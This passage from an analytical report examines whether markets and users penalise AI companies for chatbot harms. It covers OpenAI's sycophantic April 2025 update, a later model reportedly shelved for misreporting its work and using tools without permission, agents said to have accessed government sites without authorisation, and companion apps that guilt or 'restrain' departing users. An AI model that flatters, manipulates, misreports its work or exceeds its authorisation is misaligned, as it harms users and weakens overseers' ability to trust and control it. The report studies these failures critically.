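The American study leaves out companies that were private at the time, including OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had more recorded incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. The event studies also leave out private companies, because they have no public share price. The evidence therefore comes mainly from companies for which chatbots are a sideline. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the matched incidents, and a harm that would alarm a start-up's investors may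 be too small for companies like these to report. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of 150 incidents in which its AI systems injured workers or failed users.

Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, reported that American law gives AI developers no broad duty to reveal dangerous or deceptive behaviour by their models if it has not yet caused concrete harm. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, proposed that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, build on its 2023 rule for cybersecurity incidents by defining which AI incidents investors need to hear about, such as systematic model failures and major outages. Such a rule might still miss a manipulative chatbot, because the company would not see a design that keeps people chatting as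 a failure.

### Risks that investors had already priced in

Allmendinger and colleagues report that Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial intelligence: Problems and bias*, found that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors who knew about a risk may have allowed for it in the price they paid, so they learn less from the incident.

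Company size could also explain this pattern. Eight companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft, account for 87% of the disclosed incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' data, and Song and colleagues found that large firms' shares fall less after a failure. A fair test would compare companies that had disclosed the risk with companies of similar size that had not.

If investors allow for AI risks in advance, they might demand a higher return from the companies most exposed to them. Those companies would then pay more to raise money, even in years without a scandal. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, looked for this effect using 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025. She measured the daily amount of news about different kinds of AI risk and how strongly each company's shares moved when that amount changed unexpectedly. The articles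 yielded usable measures for four kinds of risk: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm.

Only misinformation had a reliable effect. Shares that rose most with misinformation news earned 0.49% to 0.57% more a month, or about 6% to 7% a year, than those that rose least or fell, after adjusting for other known influences on returns. But misinformation news mostly peaked around political events, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and American executive orders. Shen concludes that investors were probably responding to uncertainty about AI policy, so her result doesn't show that they demand a higher return from a company because its chatbot gives false information.

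Standard finance theory predicts that most harms caused by a single company will carry no such premium. Investors who own shares in hundreds of companies lose little when one has a scandal, so they don't demand extra return for that risk. The expected cost of a scandal still lowers the share price, but a manipulative design can raise the price by more than that. With a 5% yearly chance of exposure, it did so for the hypothetical company introduced at the start, and well-informed investors who cared only about money would want that company to keep the design.

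Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, found signs that investors do mark down shares for social risks. They used ESG scores, which rate how firms handle environmental, social and governance matters. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, low scorers' shares returned 4 percentage points less than high scorers' shares, even after the researchers adjusted for how much each firm stood to gain from AI. The difference came mainly from the social part of the score, especially data privacy and security. Option prices also suggested greater fear of large losses, since investors can use options to insure against a fall.

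However, this evidence covers only two weeks, and companies with low scores differ from others in many ways. Anything else that hurt them in that time would look like a reaction to ChatGPT, which is again the problem of shared shocks. Even a real effect would reflect fear of AI's risks in general rather than punishment for anything a company had done.

### Bad press without lost business

*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents and collected 68 documented conversations in which a chatbot or similar system misbehaved. The main harm to the organisation running the system was reputational damage in almost 90% of cases, legal liability in just over 10%, and financial loss in only two cases. One of those two was Bard's error, which, according to the paper, contributed to Alphabet's $100 billion loss.

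Le Jeune and colleagues use "reputation damage" more broadly than the economists do. They count critical coverage in the international press as serious damage, even if no customers leave. As they acknowledge, they also relied on publicly reported failures, so a failure almost had to attract bad publicity to be included. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show how often a company loses business because of a failure.

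In 69% of cases, the organisations changed nothing about how the system operated afterwards. They patched it in 19% and shut it down in 12%. Some of the unchanged cases were probably trivial, but organisations evidently often leave a system unrepaired despite bad publicity.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* describes a more active response to AI failures, based on media articles about 6,893 incidents. Articles on roughly four out of five incidents reported a restriction or correction of the system, legal or regulatory action, a financial measure or a denial. This share includes responses by regulators and courts as well as companies, and counts a denial the same as a repair. The researchers did not check whether anyone carried out the announced measures.

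### Whether the victims were customers

In research on corporate misconduct that began long before chatbots, the American economist John Karpoff and several co-authors found that the reputational penalty a company suffers in the market depends on who was harmed. The penalty is often much larger than any fine when a company cheats its customers or investors, but there is little or none when it harms outsiders.

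One way to estimate how much a company loses in reputation when its misconduct becomes known is to take the total fall in its value and subtract what investors expect it to pay in fines and damages. In cases of false accounting, the estimate must also exclude the part of the fall that only corrects a share price inflated by the false accounts.

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) applied this method to 585 companies that the SEC had pursued for financial misrepresentation. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, plus $0.36 in expected legal penalties and $2.71 from damage to its reputation, as investors and business partners stopped trusting it.

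By contrast, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much value as they faced in legal penalties, so almost none of the loss could be attributed to reputation. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) found the same divide among financial firms in Britain, where reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines but occurred only when the victims were customers or investors.

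Klein and Leffler's model explains the difference. Customers who learn that a company cheated them expect it to happen again, so they leave or insist on a lower price. People downstream of a polluting factory aren't its customers, so they can't stop buying from it, and the factory's customers still receive the product they paid for. Some customers may boycott it on principle, but apparently too few to matter much, so only the law can make the harm expensive for the company.

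The evidence on AI suggests the same thing. Song and colleagues found the largest losses after failures of accuracy, which mostly hurt a product's users, and the smallest after failures of fairness, which often hurt outsiders, such as job applicants rejected by an employer's software. The cyberattack studies found a clear loss after data breaches, which often expose customers' data, but none after ransomware attacks. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, companies disclosed the risk behind most system failures but almost never disclosed the risk of harm to society at large.

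Privacy failures fit less well, since they also hurt customers but came third in Song and colleagues' order, perhaps because users may find a loss of privacy harder to notice than a wrong answer. Alphabet's loss in February 2023 fits worst, since Bard's error cheated nobody. Google faced no obvious fine, so Karpoff's method would classify the whole abnormal loss of $89 billion as lost reputation, although much of it probably reflected fear of Microsoft. The method counts any bad news that arrives with the misconduct as damage to reputation.

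None of these AI studies subtracts legal penalties from the companies' losses, so they can't show whether accuracy failures cost more because customers lose trust or because they are better placed to sue. Allmendinger and colleagues emphasize the legal side, arguing that public authorities could use fines to turn harms to the public into financial risks that companies would have to disclose.

Manipulative chatbots mostly harm their own users. Karpoff's studies found that companies lose more when they harm customers or investors than when they harm outsiders, so this manipulation should be expensive. But the customers and investors in those studies eventually learned they had been cheated, often because a regulator announced it. Users flattered by a chatbot may never find out. And if advertisers provide the income, they are the paying customers, and they lose nothing when a chatbot keeps people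 talking.

The closest category in the filings is overreliance and unsafe use, which covers people who trust an AI system too much or use it dangerously. In more than half of the incidents involving this type of risk, the company never disclosed it. Tesla does warn investors about misuse of its driver-assistance systems, whose failures have led to crashes and recalls. Alphabet, Meta and Snap disclose little about the corresponding risks of their chatbots. They may consider these risks too small to matter to companies of their size, or they may not expect users' reactions to cost them money.

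## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that many complained, and by Monday the company was withdrawing it. Unlike Bard's wrong answer, the flattery had a commercial upside, because people in a trial liked the new version and came back more often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave the company's account of the decision a week later. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

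### How OpenAI chose the update

Most people who opened ChatGPT in spring 2025 got GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024 and updated several times since. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, had come from consumer software companies and wanted metrics to guide his decisions. In early 2023, OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used the chatbot. Turley told the *Times* that this was controversial because colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used it. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important metric.

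For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different training recipe. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on some users in an A/B test. The winner was a version staff called HH. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH still had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a new version and judge how it behaves. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. A member of the team told the *Times* that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

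OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. It says that some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off but were more worried about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the testers' formal reports were more cautious than their conversations on Slack. But if the employees are right, people inside OpenAI had identified the problem before the launch. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technology officials of the American government, asked who had authorised the release, since OpenAI's account names nobody, and what the company's internal documents showed about the risk.

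OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable A/B test results and the judgement of its own staff. It wrote that it launched HH because of the positive signals from users who had tried it, and called this "the wrong call". The staff had no data to counter the A/B test, because OpenAI did not test models for sycophancy before release. Its rival Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Sycophancy was already against OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, but the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm that malicious users might do with the model, so a chatbot that flattered ordinary users would pass them.

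Georgetown Law points to other signs of haste. The *Financial Times* reported on 10 April that OpenAI had substantially reduced the time and resources for safety testing. On 15 April, OpenAI dropped "mass manipulation" from the risks its safety framework covers before a release. Neither change has a demonstrated connection with HH.

### Why users' ratings favoured flattery

In reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, a model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

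The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down often means something went wrong, but users also tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and the other changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

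An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the candid answer higher, while users' ratings favour the flattering one. If w is the weight on users' ratings, then

total score = (1 − w) × primary score + w × rating score

| Answer | Primary score | Rating score | Total if w = 30% | Total if w = 40% |
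|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Training favours the candid answer below a weight of 37.5% and flattery above it. A team that separately tests one change worth 30 percentage points and another worth 10 will find each harmless, but combining them brings the weight to 40% and produces a flattering model. OpenAI has not published its real weights, but it described a similar pattern. Its engineers test many adjustments separately and then merge them, and its early assessment was that changes that each looked beneficial may together have tipped the model towards sycophancy. Besides the ratings, the update changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

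The A/B test was badly suited to catching the flattery because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers users prefer, and how much they use the product. A model that has learned to please people will do well on all of these. Picking the candidate version with the highest user return rate can also add to the flattery, even if the candidates differ in flattery only by chance.

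Another problem is that users can rate an answer before they find out whether it was right. In its first explanation, on 29 April, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant can give a thumbs-up within seconds. If the business fails a year later, they are unlikely to go back and correct the rating.

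In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That would help with advice users come to regret, but it depends on how the company measures satisfaction. Daily return already covers a longer period than a thumbs-up, and HH won on that measure too. The company's own research also gives reason to doubt that frequent use means a chatbot is doing people good. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and studied 981 people who used it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often, so this doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them. Still, a company would be wrong to count all their visits as evidence of a good product.

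### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the update had improved intelligence and personality. Users started complaining right away. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Others posted more worrying exchanges. According to Georgetown Law, one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised them for speaking the truth so clearly. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

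By Sunday 27 April the company had decided to abandon HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Most users therefore had HH for three or four days.

The people in the A/B test had liked HH, the version that the public then ridiculed. This may be because the two groups differed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's most vocal users hated HH, and a loud minority can hate a product that the average user enjoys. Flattery may also work best in private. Someone told that their idea is brilliant may believe it, at least until they see screenshots of ChatGPT calling everybody's idea brilliant. Users in a small trial have little chance to compare responses, but thousands can do so after a full release.

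HH flattered users so blatantly that exposure was almost certain, and everyone knew which company to blame. The harm to OpenAI is harder to measure. It had no public share price that could fall, and ChatGPT grew from about 500 million weekly users that spring to 800 million by the autumn, which makes any loss of customers hard to detect. The visible effects were embarrassment, lost staff time and the loss of whatever extra daily use HH would have brought. OpenAI may also have avoided a larger loss by acting within days.

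### The March version

OpenAI restored GG, the version from late March, which was also sycophantic. After the withdrawal, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, and GG was one of them. The company didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI said it was testing further fixes, but GPT-4o remained the default model until 7 August, about 100 days after the withdrawal.

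The backlash led OpenAI to remove the obvious flattery within days, but the milder kind stayed in place for months, perhaps partly because the people it affected most didn't complain. In March, Altman and other leaders had received a wave of emails from users who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT and felt that it understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this alerted the company to the new behaviour. A company that waits for complaints will miss customers who are losing touch with reality, because they can send much the same emails as satisfied customers.

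OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of them died, and some families later sued. Not all of these cases began with the March version, and nobody has shown how many of these people would have been safe with a less flattering one.

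The backlash also had slower effects. OpenAI's main conclusion from the HH episode was that it urgently needed tests for sycophancy, and it sped up work on them. The episode, the MIT study and users' reports led the company to recognise that ChatGPT could cause serious problems for people in fragile mental states. In June, Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, presented his team's plans to make the chatbot safer for these users.

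### Complaints that GPT-5 was cold

GPT-5, which became the default on 7 August, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October the American organisation Common Sense Media and a team of psychiatrists at Stanford University compared it with GPT-4o. They found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems and at giving advice that fitted the user's condition, although it missed harmful patterns over a long conversation. The MIT group also found that GPT-5 responded significantly better in simulated crises, but said that it still responded poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

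When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, many users wanted the old model back. Some said that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had given them no time to adjust. The programmer Willison (2025) noted on his blog that GPT-4o disappeared from a customer's account as soon as GPT-5 arrived. ITPro's *OpenAI thought it hit a home run with GPT-5* reported that users threatened to cancel their subscriptions.

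On 8 August, the day after GPT-5 launched, Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for subscribers to the paid ChatGPT Plus plan and to watch usage when deciding how long to keep it. By 12 August all paying users could select it again. He also promised to make GPT-5 warmer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* reports that Altman was uneasy about how attached people had become to particular models.

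In Klein and Leffler's model, customers punish a firm for lowering quality. In August, however, some customers threatened to leave after OpenAI had made its product safer. The company gave in to users' protests about as fast as it had in April, but this time users wanted the model that was more likely to validate a delusion.

The protest was only partly a demand for flattery, because GPT-5's launch also went badly in other ways. The mechanism that chooses which model answers a question broke for part of the first day, and Willison quotes Altman as saying that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* also lists usage limits among the problems. OpenAI (2026) said it restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to the new model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

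Warmth is also different from sycophancy, since a chatbot can be kind to someone while explaining why their business plan won't work. A user who misses GPT-4o may miss its friendliness, its agreement or both. Researchers would need experiments that vary the two separately to learn which matters more.

### Code Orange

By October, Heidecke's team at OpenAI had examined a sample of conversations from after GPT-5's release. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, and of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. With 800 million weekly users, these percentages correspond to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures don't show how much GPT-5 had helped, since OpenAI had no comparable count for GPT-4o.

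In the middle of the month, Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and so could relax the chatbot's restrictions. Customers could choose a personality for it, such as "candid" or "friendly", and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with it. OpenAI said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being.

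The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. Four employees with access to the company's Slack told the *Times* that he said OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year. A 5% rise in less than three months equals growth of more than 20% a year.

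A company can reach such a target honestly, for example by answering questions better or by attracting people who have never used a chatbot. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the *Times* that returning users show that ChatGPT is useful, but HH had also brought people back more often. The target made it harder for staff to object to the next version that did so.

Competition had a similar effect. In the standard account, rivals discipline a firm because its customers can switch to them. In his message, Turley treated the risk of losing users to rivals as a reason to make a safer chatbot more appealing. That could lead to a better product or to more flattery, depending on what users want and what they can detect.

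### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said this was because its newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, now had the improvements that GPT-4o's supporters had asked for, including controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It didn't mention sycophancy or safety as a reason. In the same announcement, it promised to reduce overly cautious or preachy responses.

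Supporters protested again. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that a podcast interviewing Altman received thousands of messages about the model. Some users complained that the guardrails in OpenAI's newer models discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. According to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could keep using GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, and developers could still reach it through OpenAI's programming interface. Some users used that interface to build their own replacements.

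Quiroz-Gutierrez put the 0.1% at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. That assumption is probably too low, since the *Times* wrote of hundreds of millions of users a day. With the previous autumn's 800 million weekly users, 0.1% would be 800,000 people. The percentage also understates how popular GPT-4o was among those who could choose it, because free users had no access. If one user in twenty paid, for instance, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users.

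Even so, the retirement put little of OpenAI's income at risk. Losing 100,000 subscribers at $20 a month would have cost the company $24 million a year, roughly 0.1% of its revenue, and losing 800,000 would have cost it about 1%. Many would have stayed, and keeping an old model running also costs money. OpenAI had given in to protest during a troubled launch but resisted it once most customers had moved on. The decision is therefore weak evidence of whether the company would give up a flattering design that many people were still using.

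### The new launch rules and GPT-6.1 Astra

In its account of 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to change how it approves new versions of ChatGPT. It would treat behavioural problems, such as hallucination, deception and an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. This commitment, which directly addressed the HH decision, applied even when the evidence was only indirect or came from testers' impressions, and even when the A/B test looked good.

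OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before release. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Its account of what had gone wrong was unusually specific for a company that had released the faulty update a week earlier. But Georgetown Law pointed out that by the end of July 2025, OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

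On 28 September 2026, Zeff reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing (*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The company had planned to release it in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold.

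Saachi Jain, by then OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it was also worse at asking permission before going ahead with tasks, and that it sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes a statement from Jain that the model had improved on "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting on its work.

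This fits what OpenAI had promised. In May 2025 the company admitted that it had used its deception tests mainly to track progress, not to block launches directly. Sixteen months later, deception was one of two reasons it cancelled a major release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) schedules alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend, for when the company first uses a model internally.

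In some ways, however, the case was easier than HH's. The model had done poorly on formal tests, so OpenAI didn't have to disregard favourable numbers because of testers' impressions. The reports of the decision mention no A/B test that the model had won. Paying customers would also hate most of its faults. Someone who delegates work to an AI system needs to know what it did, and a business could suffer badly if the system exceeded its permission. There was still some tension with commercial appeal, since OpenAI had to balance the model's greater persistence against its unauthorised behaviour, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). But a model that misreports its work is closer to a defective product than to a flattering one, and companies have good commercial reasons to fix defects.

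OpenAI was also under heavy outside pressure. AI systems from several companies had escaped their limits that summer. The week before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. Altman was calling for slower development across the industry, and AI executives were due to meet President Donald Trump the next day. Another incident would have done the company serious legal and political harm. Jain said that OpenAI sets an extremely high bar for models it ships to users. The decision is equally consistent with that standard and with fear of regulators, and both may well have contributed.

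According to Zeff, OpenAI planned to work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be more capable than GPT-6.1 Astra. It therefore gave up the income from one release, and perhaps some ground to competitors, but not the business of selling more capable models.

The 2025 rule would face a harder test if OpenAI had another version like HH while no journalist or regulator was paying attention. Such a version would bring people back more often, but staff would suspect that it flattered them. Outsiders would have little way of knowing if OpenAI had turned one down, and they would also struggle to notice if it had released one that was subtle enough.

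## Companion apps that discourage users from leaving

Replies to a user's goodbye are easier to study from outside a company than flattery, which can look much like kindness. If a user says they want to go, a reply that discourages them from leaving works against a wish they have just stated. Companion apps have more reason than most chatbots to send such replies, because their users come for the conversation itself, often without a question whose answer would end the visit.

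*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) describes an audit of how these apps reply when users say goodbye and a series of experiments on how people react to those replies. De Freitas, of Harvard Business School, did the research with Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp. According to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), they first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. Between 11% and 20% did, depending on the data set, and on some apps more than half did after longer conversations. A goodbye shows that a user is about to leave while the app still has time to stop them.

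### The audit

For the audit, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o play the user. It chatted with an app for four exchanges and then sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this in 200 separate conversations on each of six apps, and two people independently judged whether the app's reply to the farewell was manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes | Share |
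|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

Versions of the paper give different overall rates of manipulative replies. The latest gives 37%, which matches the counts for the five apps other than Flourish (374 manipulative replies to 1,000 goodbyes). An older version gave 43%, possibly because it also left out Chai, which would produce that figure. Including all six apps would give 31%. None of these is the rate that real users experience, because the average counts every app equally, however many people use it, and no real users took part.

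The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Plea | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Hint | "By the way I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
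| Restraint | The chatbot pretends to grab the user by the arm | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user had said nothing | 3% |

Flourish is a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, a company that commits itself to a social purpose alongside profit. It gave no manipulative replies in 200 attempts to leave, so its true rate is probably below 1.5%. This shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave without manipulating them. But Flourish is a single app, and its legal form, its purpose and its way of earning money could each explain the result. Rates also vary widely among the other apps, with PolyBuzz's more than four times Chai's.

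The audit can't show whether anyone at these companies intended the characters to discourage users from leaving. The behaviour may come from developers' instructions, from training that rewards longer chats, or from the human conversations and stories that language models learn from. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and some characters on such apps were created by other users.

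### Curiosity and anger

To test whether these replies keep people talking, the researchers built a companion chatbot called Jessie and analysed 1,161 people's conversations with it, which lasted about 15 minutes. Each participant then sent a farewell and got one of six replies, chosen at random. One was a friendly goodbye, and the other five covered every tactic from the audit except ignoring the goodbye. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

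After the friendly goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When Jessie hinted that it had something left to tell them ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"), they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. When it pretended to restrain them, they sent 1.59 messages and stayed for 63 seconds. The other three tactics had smaller effects, but all kept people engaged more than the friendly goodbye did.

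Hinting at one more thing to say increased the number of messages almost sixteenfold, mainly because hardly anyone writes anything after an ordinary goodbye. The increase was a little over three messages and 80 seconds. Some of that comes from the tactic itself, since people have to ask to hear the one more thing.

Participants also rated how they felt when they read Jessie's reply, and the researchers tested which feelings could explain the extra chatting. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect. Anger was linked to more messages and more words under every tactic, but not to more time, which suggests that angry people sent a quick protest and left. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the extra chatting.

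The researchers then read 250 of the conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of these participants said again that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. When the chatbot pretended to grab one person, that person suggested talking again after eight that evening. People seem to say goodbye to software as politely as they would to a person, which gives the chatbot another chance to keep them talking.

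Another experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hint with a neutral goodbye after either 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. The hint worked equally well after both, so its effect doesn't depend on users being attached. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57.

The researchers take the flat enjoyment scores as a sign that the hint manipulates people rather than pleasing them. But the questions were about the moment just after Jessie's reply, when participants judged whether carrying on would be fun, not whether the extra minutes had been enjoyable. Some people may have stayed out of curiosity and been glad they did.

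### What a clingy goodbye might cost

To study the risks for companies, the researchers showed 1,137 people a short exchange on an invented app, Companiona. A user said they were leaving, and the chatbot gave either a neutral reply or one of the five manipulative replies. Participants then rated, on 100-point scales, how inclined they would be to stop using the app and to criticise it to others.

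The table combines these ratings with the results of the Jessie experiment. It shows how many extra messages and hours each tactic would add over 1,000 goodbyes, compared with a friendly reply.

| Reply | Extra messages | Extra hours | Intent to quit | Intent to criticise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly or neutral | – | – | 46 | 35 |
| Hint | 3,370 | 23 | 43 | 36 |
| Restraint | 1,360 | 13 | 74 | 67 |
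| Pressing for an answer | 1,230 | 11 | 60 | 52 |
| Leaving too soon | 750 | 8 | 48 | 39 |
| Plea | 700 | 7 | 70 | 62 |

The hint kept people longest and provoked no measurable backlash. The plea was the least effective tactic, yet it angered people nearly as much as restraint did. Restraint and the plea also made participants more likely to think the company deserved a lawsuit. The average rating was 37 for restraint and 31 for the plea, compared with 17 for the neutral reply.

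The ratings of intent to quit aren't probabilities, so estimating lost users from them requires assumptions. This estimate assumes that each additional point makes one more user in 10,000 quit, and that a user who quits would otherwise have chatted for an hour a day for another 60 days. Restraint raises intent to quit by 28 points, so over 1,000 goodbyes it would drive away 2.8 users. The company would gain 13 hours of chat and lose about 170. With the plea, it would gain 7 hours and lose about 146. With the hint, it would gain 23 hours and lose none.

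Whether restraint is worthwhile for the company depends on how long users would have stayed. If the average user would have quit after four more days anyway, restraint would lose the company only 11 hours and would be worthwhile. This matters because companion apps lose many of their users over time, as De Freitas and his colleagues point out. In Klein and Leffler's terms, such an app has few future sales to lose.

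The company also profits from the extra hours only if they bring in money. They are worth more to an app that sells adverts or in-app purchases, as Talkie does, than to one that charges only a flat fee.

Even the hint may lose the company more chat time than the table shows. Only about 190 people read each reply, so the estimate of its effect on intent to quit could be off by about 6 points in either direction. Average intent to quit fell by almost 3 points, but the data are also consistent with a true rise of 3.5 points. On the assumptions above, that rise would lose the company 21 hours of chat and cancel nearly all of the gain. The neutral reply was also rather curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), and the hint might have compared less well with a warm goodbye.

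These are also the stated intentions of people who read one exchange on a fictional app. People often say they will quit a service and then keep using it. But a hint that seems harmless once could become irritating when it follows every goodbye for a month. An experiment that followed real users for several months would be much more informative.

### Noticing the manipulation

The strongest predictor of backlash was how manipulative participants found the reply, which mattered more consistently than how rude or negative it seemed. This supports the idea that a company loses business through manipulation only when users notice it.

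Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, quotes De Freitas as saying that people are "not very good at detecting" the manipulation in a hint. But participants rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral reply, which suggests they detected at least some of it. They were still no more inclined to quit or complain. People may need to find a message quite manipulative, or unpleasant as well, before they hold it against the company.

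Noticing a manipulative tactic can also make it less effective. De Freitas reports that people who perceived manipulative intent were less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. But this protection is only partial. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on tools that defend users against manipulative chatbots, cites earlier research in which people recognised a manipulative design and still reported that it had influenced them.

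The audit shows that the apps were not using the tactics that would suit them best. Restraint and pleas, which provoked the most backlash, made up about a third of the tactics, and the hint was much less common than the two combined. A company that had carefully tested its goodbyes on people like the participants would have used the hint more than restraint and pleas. Perhaps the companies had never tuned these replies, or perhaps pleas work better on someone who has talked to the same companion for months than on a participant who met Jessie 15 minutes earlier.

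### Users in longer relationships

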